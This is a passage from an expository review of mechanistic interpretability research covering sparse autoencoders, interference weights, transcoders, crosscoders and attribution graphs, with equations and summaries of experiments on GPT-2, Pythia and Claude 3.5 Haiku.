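The alternative was to leave the model alone and extract the features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. For a vector x of neuron activations, it computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

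x ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Wₑ, bₑ and b_d are trained weights and biases. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

The penalty makes recovery possible. Because there are more features than neurons, infinitely many combinations of features could have produced the same activations. In the pentagon, the same point can represent feature 2 alone or features 1 and 3 together. The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the combination with less total activation, which is usually correct when features are rare. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple network to more powerful methods partly because those methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

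"Towards Monosemanticity" applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders were trained on 8 billion activation vectors and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, and the paper examined one set of 4,096 most closely. An annotator scored samples of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the model's loss.

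This was good evidence that sparse autoencoders give researchers better units than neurons do, though the features they recovered varied with the number requested. The run with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The run with 4,096 had three, one of which fired mainly on base64 that encodes ordinary text, and larger runs had more. The connections researchers find between features therefore depend partly on how many features they request.

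### Logit weights that made no sense

Once they had features, Bricken and colleagues could return to reading weights. In a one-layer model, a feature affects the logits almost linearly, so they multiplied each feature's direction by the MLP output matrix, then by an approximation of layer normalization, and then by the unembedding matrix. This is path expansion with a feature in place of the input token. The result is a logit weight for each token in the vocabulary, which shows how much the feature raises or lowers that token's score. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so they shifted each feature's logit weights to make their median zero.

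One feature responds to Hebrew text. A histogram of its logit weights shows a small group of tokens far to the right, made up of Hebrew characters and fragments of characters. These fit the feature's apparent function, which is to predict more Hebrew when the text is Hebrew. Most other tokens form a large hump around zero. The hump is harder to explain because it contains thousands of small positive and negative connections to tokens unrelated to Hebrew.

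Using a threshold to exclude the hump won't always work, as the histogram for a base64 feature shows. This histogram also has a group of relevant tokens on the right, but the hump blends gradually into it. Almost any string of English letters can appear in base64. The token "fr", for example, is both a plausible piece of base64 and a common abbreviation for French, so a sensible model would raise its score only slightly. Some useful weights are therefore no larger than the apparently meaningless ones.

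The researchers had also trained another transformer on the same data, with the same settings but a different random seed. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar set of tokens. A feature for Arabic script had a close match. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. On a scatter plot of the logit weights, with one model on each axis, the Arabic tokens cluster in the top right corner, where both features raise the tokens' scores, and the other tokens form a nearly shapeless cloud.

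A more extreme case is a pair of features for abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. The only token with a large weight in both models was the full stop that follows "pone", which is the token the feature is useful for predicting.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that the cloud was "weight interference", meaning that the model might do best with all those weights at zero but can't achieve this because its features share space with others. The scatter plots support part of this hypothesis. If two training runs agree on some weights and give apparently random values to the rest, the training data evidently does little to determine the rest. This doesn't prove that superposition is responsible. The researchers noted that, for the PLOS ONE features, other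 parts of the model may already have made most tokens so unlikely that the features' effect on them hardly matters. On either account, it is a mistake to read the weights as a description of what the model does.

They checked the large weights by removing a feature and running the model. Without the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, as the weights implied. They also compared matching features in the two models by multiplying each activation by the logit weight of the token that came next, which ignores weights to tokens that never appear. The two models agreed closely on this measure. Some information about the data was enough to separate most of the signal from the noise, and later attempts to filter weights used this idea.

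### Weight superposition

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already described the underlying problem in general form, in a short note by Olah. Suppose a small model imitates a larger one that has room for every feature. Write W\*ᵢⱼ for the ideal weight from feature j in one layer to feature i in the next. The small model stores feature j along a direction uⱼ and feature i along a direction vᵢ. To act on the stored features, its actual weight matrix should be roughly

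W ≃ Σᵢⱼ W\*ᵢⱼ vᵢ uⱼᵀ.

The weights, like the features, are now in superposition. Reading W along a source feature's direction and a target feature's direction gives the ideal weight between them plus a contribution from each of the other ideal weights. That contribution is proportional to the overlap between the two weights' source features times the overlap between their target features.

Suppose two layers each store five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, and the ideal circuit contains a single connection of strength 1, from feature 1 to feature 1. Reading the small model's weights yields 25 connections, all nonzero. The virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is 1 × −0.81, or −0.81. The virtual weight from feature 3 to feature 3 is −0.81 × −0.81, or about 0.65, even though feature 3 is not part of the ideal circuit. Overlaps between features can be much smaller in a residual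 stream with thousands of dimensions, but there may be millions of features that overlap.

Olah noticed that interference between features in superposition always seemed harmful, but interference between weights in superposition seemed to help sometimes, when the errors from one connection pushed in a direction that was useful for another.

The same update reported that attention heads might be in superposition, with several heads sharing several skip-trigrams. The team had trained small models on sets of skip-trigrams that no single head can store without errors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described how a two-head version solves the task. One head always predicts as though the earlier token in the skip-trigram were present, and the other cancels that prediction unless it finds the token. The researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was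 the best name for this.

A year later, superposition seemed less of a barrier. In "The Next Five Hurdles", part of Anthropic's update of July 2024, Olah wrote that he would previously have named it as the most important open problem in the field, but that sparse autoencoders had brought very significant progress. He listed five problems that remained:

- Missing features: autoencoders recover only some of a model's features.
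- Cross-layer superposition: a feature may be spread over several layers.
- Attention superposition: the work of attention may be spread over several heads.
- Interference weights: features that overlap have connections that serve no purpose.
- Zooming out: even a complete set of small circuits would not amount to an understanding of the whole model.

Interference weights were on the list because better features would not remove them. Even a perfect autoencoder would describe features that share a small space, and the virtual weights between them would still include the interference this causes. Olah was still fairly optimistic, because researchers could work on the five problems in parallel. He thought autoencoders might be missing a great many features. One with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee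 shops there, which suggested that the model has at least a hundred times as many features.

The July 2024 update also warned about the 2021 method. Other members of the team had tried to reproduce the skip-trigram tables and found the results unexpectedly sensitive to how they trained the models. In their best runs, around 25% to 75% of the skip-trigram entries were interpretable, besides many copying entries. They advised being suspicious of any table where less than about 10% were interpretable, since a reader might be "interpreting" mirages. To choose which source tokens to display, they multiplied the weights by how often the tokens occur in the training data. The 2021 team had also done this in part, so even the original tables relied on some data to bring the sensible entries to the top.

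### Reproducing the pattern in a toy model

The scatter plots did not show whether superposition alone could produce such a cloud of useless weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly tested this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (July 2025), an informal note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence. They write that their concern about such weights predates *Toy Models*, and they credit Josh Batson with discovering the scatter plots that made it concrete.

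They considered two definitions of interference. One compares the observed virtual weights, U, with a set of ideal weights:

U = U_ideal + U_interference.

The ideal weights are roughly those one would get by giving every pair of features its own adjustable weight and continuing to train. Interference is the difference between the actual weights and these ideal ones. The other definition is based on removing one weight at a time and measuring the change in the model's loss, written ΔL(Uᵢⱼ). A weight is real if removing it makes predictions worse, and interference if removing it changes nothing or improves them.

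The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a connection should have strength 0.5, but superposition has pushed it to 0.8. Under the first definition, 0.3 of the weight is interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real as long as the model performs better with it than without it. Comparing with ideal weights is also difficult because extra training may give the enlarged model connections that the small one never learned. The difference between their weights would then include these missing connections as well as interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the team's later work on a trained transformer, adopted the definition based on loss.

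The first toy model has the same form as the pentagon, with 100 features, 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. Its virtual weights form a 100-by-100 matrix, U = WᵀW. The intended circuit is the identity, so only the 100 diagonal entries out of 10,000 are part of it. The researchers stopped training early because this gave a closer match to what they had seen in the language model.

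A histogram of the entries looks like the one for the Hebrew feature, with a hump around zero and a separate group of larger weights to the right. Here, though, the researchers could colour each weight by its effect on the loss and confirm that the separate group was the useful one. When they retrained the model with a different seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, and the other weights were unrelated between the two. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, while the others became more structured but still did not match.

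The toy model is the strongest support for the interpretation in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The researchers knew its intended circuit, and superposition alone was enough to produce both the hump and the cloud. This doesn't rule out other causes in the language model.

### When size is no guide

The identity model is too easy in one respect. Its real and interference weights hardly overlap, so a threshold on size would separate them, whereas the base64 histogram suggested that real models are messier. Olah and colleagues therefore replaced the identity with a more complicated circuit,

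y = ReLU(Ax + v),

where A is a random matrix and every entry of v is −0.1. Since A need not be symmetric, they allowed the model to use different weights for compressing and reading out:

h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b).

The virtual weights are now W_up W_down. The model has 128 features in 16 dimensions, each active 30% of the time. The matrix A consists of 8 separate blocks of 16 features, and features connect only within their own block. About a tenth of the possible connections in each block exist, with strengths between 0 and 1. The intended circuit therefore has about 200 connections, but the model has 16,384 virtual weights.

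In this model, real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Some real weights were smaller than some interference weights, so any size threshold would either discard part of the circuit or keep some of the interference. The researchers had to choose settings carefully to produce this overlap while also making two training runs differ without splitting into two sharply distinct solutions. They managed this only in models they had not trained to convergence. The toy model shows that such overlap can occur, but it gives little evidence of how common it is in a large, thoroughly trained model.

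They also returned to features that appear together, this time with two sets of 100 features each. On any input, only features from one set could be active. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and included very large negative values. Overlap between features that never occur together does little harm, so training does little to remove it. This overlap can produce large virtual weights between features that never interact on real text.

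### Cheap ways to find the real weights

Both definitions are impractical for large models. Comparing with ideal weights requires storing and training a separate number for every pair of features, and measuring each weight's effect on the loss requires testing every pair. Olah and colleagues were working with tens of millions of features and worried that they would eventually need billions.

They considered four cheaper measures as substitutes:

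- The size of the weight itself.
- Expected attribution, the average contribution the weight makes over a body of data.
- Target-weighted attribution, which gives more credit for effects on strongly active targets.
- Frequency, or how often the weight does anything at all.

All but the first of these measures need data as well as weights. To test the measures, the researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then checked how well each measure picked out the real weights, using the actual change in loss as an ideal baseline. Results of such tests are usually plotted as a precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of selected weights that are real and recall is the share of real weights that are selected. A looser threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision.

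Olah and colleagues decided that recall was the wrong goal because some real weights matter far more than others, and a method that misses a hundred trivial ones may be better than a method that misses a single important one. They replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of ΔL over the selected weights, and found the results much more promising. Loss gain adds up the effects of removing each weight separately, so it can underrate redundant weights. If two weights have the same function, removing either one alone may barely change the loss, so both score close to zero, even though removing both could raise the loss substantially.

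Established methods for recovering sparse data from a compressed version might recover the ideal weights, but they require the compression to be linear. The 2023 note's formula for weight superposition treats it as linear, and the 2025 note gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a circuit must double each of two features, and the model has only one dimension, so it stores one feature as 1 and the other as −1. The formula adds the two ideal weights, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. But a single weight of 2 doubles both features, since it turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −2. Olah and colleagues suspected that superposed weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum, which would rule out the simplest methods of recovery.

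### Whether interference weights can be ignored

Olah and colleagues thought that whether to discard interference weights depends on why someone is looking for circuits. These weights do connect features when the model runs, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, so someone studying adversarial examples would need to keep them. For alignment, the team's priority, they expected the weights that benefit the model to matter much more, because nothing in training favors building a harmful plan out of connections that don't reduce the loss.

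They wrote that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they were "not fully convinced of it", though they thought it at least likely to be right in direction. They suggested that whether global analysis is possible may depend on it. If researchers can safely ignore interference weights, a large model might have a circuit diagram that a person could read. Otherwise, an accurate diagram has to include the noise.

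A test based on loss depends on the data used to measure the loss. If two features never occur together in that data, the weight between them has no effect on the loss, and the test counts it as interference. But the same weight has its full effect on an unusual input that activates both features. The main reason to read weights was to learn about inputs that nobody has tried, and the label "interference" is least reliable for those inputs.

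## 2024: transcoders separate the fixed part of a connection from the part that varies

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the logits was nearly linear, so they could find it by multiplying matrices. In a deeper model, a feature can also affect features in later layers through the MLP layers in between, and multiplying matrices is no longer enough to find its effect.

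Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two features that a sparse autoencoder found before the MLP layer, and a feature found after the layer copies the neuron's output. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, the neuron is off, and a small change in p has no effect. If q is 1 instead, each extra unit of p adds one unit to the later feature. The connection from p therefore has strength 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. In real models, the later feature usually combines many neurons, each of which switches on under different conditions.

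### Estimating connections with gradients

One way to deal with this is to measure the connections on particular inputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature as a node in the network. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers added error nodes for the remainder.

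They measured a feature's importance with pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but the feature takes the value it has on the second. Testing features one at a time would require a separate run for each, so the researchers estimated the effect from a gradient:

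effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature).

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the features at once. The estimate from these slopes was too low in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that samples the slope at ten points between the two values. For a connection between neighbouring features, they multiplied together the slope of m with respect to the later feature, the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the change in the earlier one. They then averaged over many examples and discarded the weak nodes and connections.

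On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the features, because a single error node can carry far more information than a neuron, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined most closely, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of the performance. The circuit was still readable, with some features detecting whether the subject was singular or plural and promoting matching verbs, and others carrying this information past the end of the clause.

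The method was also useful for changing a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The procedure did not require connections that hold for every input.

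However, such measurements don't fully show how an MLP layer behaves in general. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. A researcher who measures this still doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature would fail to activate it on some other prompts. Averaging over many prompts summarizes them but discards the information about any single one.

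### Deriving the two factors

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder is a wider MLP that takes the same input x as the original layer and learns to imitate its output, with only a few units active at a time:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Training minimizes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but it learns to reproduce its input activations. Anthropic had proposed transcoders in a January 2024 update without exploring them in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues credit a conversation with Anthropic's Joshua Batson for their interest in them.

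Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which determines what it writes there. A feature t in a later layer has activation

a(t) = ReLU(e_t · x + b_t).

If t is active, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so apart from the constant b_t, its activation is e_t · x. The vector x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If the transcoder of an earlier layer is accurate, that layer's output is approximately the sum of a(s) d_s over its features s, plus a constant. Its contribution to t is therefore

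e_t · Σ_s a(s) d_s = Σ_s a(s) (d_s · e_t).

The contribution of one feature s is a(s) × (d_s · e_t). The activation a(s) depends on the input, while the dot product d_s · e_t is a virtual weight that depends only on the trained parameters. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector S wrote corresponds to a decoder, and the direction T read along corresponds to an encoder.

A transcoder still has a nonlinearity, which now determines whether each feature is active. In the example with p and q, a transcoder could learn a feature with a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1. The connection from p would then be 1 on every input, and q would help determine whether the feature is active. The original neuron also had fixed input weights, but the transcoder's features are sparse and mostly interpretable, so a researcher can use them as the units of analysis instead of working through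 thousands of neurons.

The factorisation is approximate, and it requires an accurate transcoder and an active target. The scaling in layer normalization changes with the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues estimated it and treated it as a constant. The formula covers only direct connections. If s affects t through a third feature, the effect disappears whenever that third feature is inactive, even though both virtual weights stay the same.

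Researchers have since applied transcoders to other kinds of models. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses them on models trained on cell biology, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses them on image generators. Mazur and colleagues also write each contribution as an activation times a "virtual weight", but their virtual weight includes attention patterns frozen for one prompt and one step of image generation, so it is fixed within a single graph but can change between graphs.

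### Paths through attention

When s and t are at different positions in the text, the attention head that connects them transforms what s wrote with its OV matrix and scales the result by the fraction of attention it pays to the position of s. The contribution becomes

a(s) × A^h × (e_t · W^h_OV d_s),

where A^h is that fraction for head h. The last factor is fixed, but each head has its own, and each chain of heads adds another. Suppose the activation is 5 and the last factor is 0.8. If the head pays half its attention to the source position, t receives 2.0, and if it pays a tenth, t receives 0.4.

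Like Elhage and colleagues in some of their 2021 experiments, Dunefsky and colleagues took the attention fractions from the prompt and did not try to explain them. They argued that the OV circuit is very informative on its own, because it determines what the head moves. Leaving the attention fractions unexplained is a serious omission for behaviours such as induction, where the important step is finding the right token to attend to.

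### Comparing transcoders with sparse autoencoders

Transcoders would be of little use if their features were less interpretable or less accurate than those of sparse autoencoders, so Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small and on versions of Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Both had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and were trained on 60 million tokens. They then replaced the MLP layer's output with the output of each and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

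For a given number of active features, the transcoders did at least as well as the autoencoders, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate for the transcoders and reused it for the autoencoders, so the autoencoders might have done better with a different one.

A rater looked at the text that most activated each of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. The rater found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The difference could easily be chance, but the test gives no sign that transcoder features are less interpretable. Among the interpretable features, 16 autoencoder features and 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context.

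### Explaining features without seeing the text

In a more demanding test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what features do from their connections alone. They picked features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and did not read any text that activated them. They could see which features were active at each numbered position of a prompt and look up any fixed connection.

The fixed connections between vocabulary tokens and features were particularly helpful. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's embedding matrix gives a score for how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. The researchers call this a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature, the highest scores went to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that it detects mainly Polish surnames.

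For one of the unknown features, the connections from the current position led back to semicolon features, and those from earlier positions led to features for surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", as predicted.

They did nine of these studies and counted five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one failure, they expected a feature to respond to biology as a subject of study, but it responded to other sciences as well. In one success, they correctly predicted that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In seven of the studies, they also avoided looking at which first-layer features were active, since those often reveal the words of the prompt. Nine features are a small sample, and the researchers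 judged their own guesses, but the results show that researchers can sometimes use fixed connections to predict what text will activate a feature.

The studies also found a weakness in the transcoders. One feature had an activation of 19.97 on "caught" in "He was caught" but only 0.81 in "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The replacement distinguished the two uses much less sharply, so a circuit read from the transcoders would miss much of how the original model distinguishes them.

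### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues had already studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and had found that neurons in the eleventh MLP layer perform much of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders on all 100 prompts of this form.

The researchers selected the features in that layer whose activations varied most between prompts. These features responded to starting years in particular ranges and raised the logits of the years that followed. Their strongest inputs on the prompts came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through a single attention head. The strongest fixed connections through that head also led to two-digit numbers, even though these make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. However, the researchers had used the prompts to choose the features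 and the head, so they did not discover the circuit from weights alone.

They then switched off all but the k most variable features or neurons, and measured the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the others. With fewer than 24 units left on, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the logits of all the years about equally. Without that feature, a few others recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

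### Averaging a fixed connection over data

The virtual weights between transcoder features still include interference, so something has to indicate which connections the model uses.

One solution is to average contributions over a large body of text. Ameisen and colleagues later named this average the expected residual attribution, or ERA, and noted that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed it. For a source s and a target t with virtual weight w(s→t), it is

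ERA(s→t) = E[1(a(t) > 0) · a(s)] × w(s→t).

E is the average over tokens, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it can stay outside the average. Researchers therefore need only one statistic for each pair of features, and can still see how much of a high score comes from the weight and how much from the data. Averages of gradients, such as those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, don't separate the two.

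Suppose S has activation 5 on 2% of tokens, T is active on all of those, and their virtual weight is 0.8. The ERA is 0.02 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.08. If another feature, U, has a virtual weight of −3.0 to T but the two are never active together, its ERA is zero. This is the right result if the −3.0 is interference. But U and T might never be active together because U always prevents T from activating, in which case the connection is important even though its ERA is zero.

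ERA also ignores connections through attention heads and, like the loss-based test for interference, depends on the choice of text. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues introduced a target-weighted variant, TWERA.

### Local and global circuits in GPT-2

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) combined transcoders for MLP layers with sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and attention outputs. They call a circuit "local" if it explains why an intermediate feature is active and "global" if it runs from the input to the logits. Both kinds describe the model on a particular input, so a global circuit in this sense is not a set of weights that hold for all inputs.

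They call the constancy of virtual weights "edge invariance". If a feature's main source is active on a new input, they expect the feature to be active too, unless something else suppresses it. This is a reasonable guess, but the feature could also stay inactive because its other sources are missing and the total falls below the threshold.

To find circuits automatically, Ge and colleagues work backwards from the chosen output and remove each weakly contributing feature as soon as they reach it, so that nothing earlier gets credit for effects that pass through it. On 20 test prompts, this preserved more of the output than removing weak features at the end. They measured this by adding up contributions within the graph, which is quick but doesn't test whether the original model follows the same steps.

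One local circuit explains a feature that is active inside square brackets. Features for opening brackets activate it and features for closing brackets suppress it, mostly through one attention head in the second layer. At the "3" in "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the opening brackets contribute about three times the feature's final activation, but the inner closing bracket cancels much of that contribution.

Ge and colleagues also split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. A feature p at the current position and a feature q at an earlier one add

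a(p) × a(q) × (d_pᵀ W_QK d_q)

to the score, and the last factor is again fixed. They used this to examine induction on a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a head attends to the first "M", mainly because a "Web" feature matches a feature at the "M" that records "Web" as the previous token. A previous-token head had supplied that record. The head then copies "M", and a single "M" feature supplies 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts it. This closely resembles the 2021 account of induction, now in terms of features in a 12-layer model with MLPs. It comes from one hand-picked sentence, however, so it says little about how often the model works this way.

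On a task where GPT-2 must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", their circuits largely agreed with earlier work on attention heads. They also found that the mechanism differed slightly when the two names at the start changed places, a difference the earlier work had not identified.

### One feature in several layers

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders usually describe one layer at a time, but a concept can remain in the residual stream for many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024), addressed this problem. It gives the example of two features that persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Training a separate autoencoder for each layer would produce 13 features, and many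 of the connections between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later. A simpler description would have three features and two connections.

A feature may also be computed across several layers. If a model has more layers than a calculation has steps, two neighbouring layers can each do part of the same step, almost as if they ran side by side. Olah listed this cross-layer superposition among the field's open problems in July 2024.

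A crosscoder learns one set of features for many layers:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l(x) + b_enc)

â^l(x) = W_dec^l f(x) + b_dec^l

Here a^l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, and â^l(x) is its reconstruction. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction in every layer, so the crosscoder can identify a feature even if the model stores it differently from one layer to the next. The training penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors.

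Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss, which suggests that the layers have much structure in common. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the others, and their directions often drifted from layer to layer. The team did not take the fading as proof of cross-layer superposition, since a model could also create a feature in one layer and amplify it in the next.

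This basic version represents cause and effect poorly, because a feature can read from later layers and write to earlier ones. The team therefore tried "cross-layer transcoders", whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a feature from layer 1 affects something in layer 10, a researcher can draw one arrow between them and skip the copies in the intervening layers. The team warned that this simpler causal description probably differs from what happens in the model.

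Ameisen and colleagues adopted cross-layer transcoders for their attribution graphs in March 2025. At 10 million features each, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with transcoders trained on each layer separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The shorter graph omits this interaction, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works that way.

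Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method still gives useful results with separate transcoders, or even with neurons. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, the open-source Circuit Tracer library began with separate transcoders and added the cross-layer kind later.

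## March 2025: how attribution graphs trace one prompt

To build an attribution graph, researchers take a prompt and the token the model produced next, then work out which features led from the prompt to that token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small 18-layer research model trained only to predict text, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method extends Dunefsky and colleagues' calculation to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). It also corrects for the transcoder's errors, so the traced model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt.

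### Equations of the cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has a group of features for each MLP layer. The features of layer ℓ read the residual stream at that layer, x^ℓ, and their activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ).

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a positive threshold, it also removes weak activations that an ordinary ReLU would keep.

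The CLT then estimates the output of each MLP layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

A feature in layer 3 has one encoder vector and one activation, but a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for every later layer.

Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖².

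The second is a penalty on activity:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ).

Here W_dec,i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and the researchers choose the values of λ and c. The tanh function rises steeply, then levels off at 1. Strengthening an already strongly active feature therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations with very long decoders.

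Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. The largest compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

In both models, larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error. But Haiku's CLT had almost twice the error of the other model's, even though it had three times as many features and used more of them on each token.

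The team estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center chip. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, partly because it would need more training text.

### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

Researchers can run the original model with the output of every MLP layer replaced by the CLT's estimate. The attention layers run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model, and they checked how often its most likely next token matched the original's. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set contained only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

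Agreement on half of such tokens is impressive for a model whose MLP layers have all been replaced, but it is too low to rely on that model to explain any particular answer. Errors compound across layers because small errors in early estimates give later features inputs unlike any in the CLT's training data, which makes their estimates worse.

The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They first ran the original model on the prompt and recorded what happened inside it, then made these changes to the replacement:

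- At every layer and position, they added the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.
- They fixed the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
- They fixed the denominators that layer normalization divides by, also at their original values.

The first MLP layer now receives the original stream, and the estimate plus the error term equals the original output. The next layer therefore receives the original stream too, and so on up to the logits, so every activation and logit matches the original.

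This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the explanation is good. A CLT that always output zero would also match perfectly, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the computation the features account for, compared with the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Changing a word in the prompt makes the stored errors and attention patterns incorrect.

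### Edges as sums over paths

An attribution graph has four types of node: the embedding of each token in the prompt, each active feature at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Edges start at embeddings, features or errors and end at features or logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not trace where the errors come from.

The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is the product introduced earlier, activation times weight:

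A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

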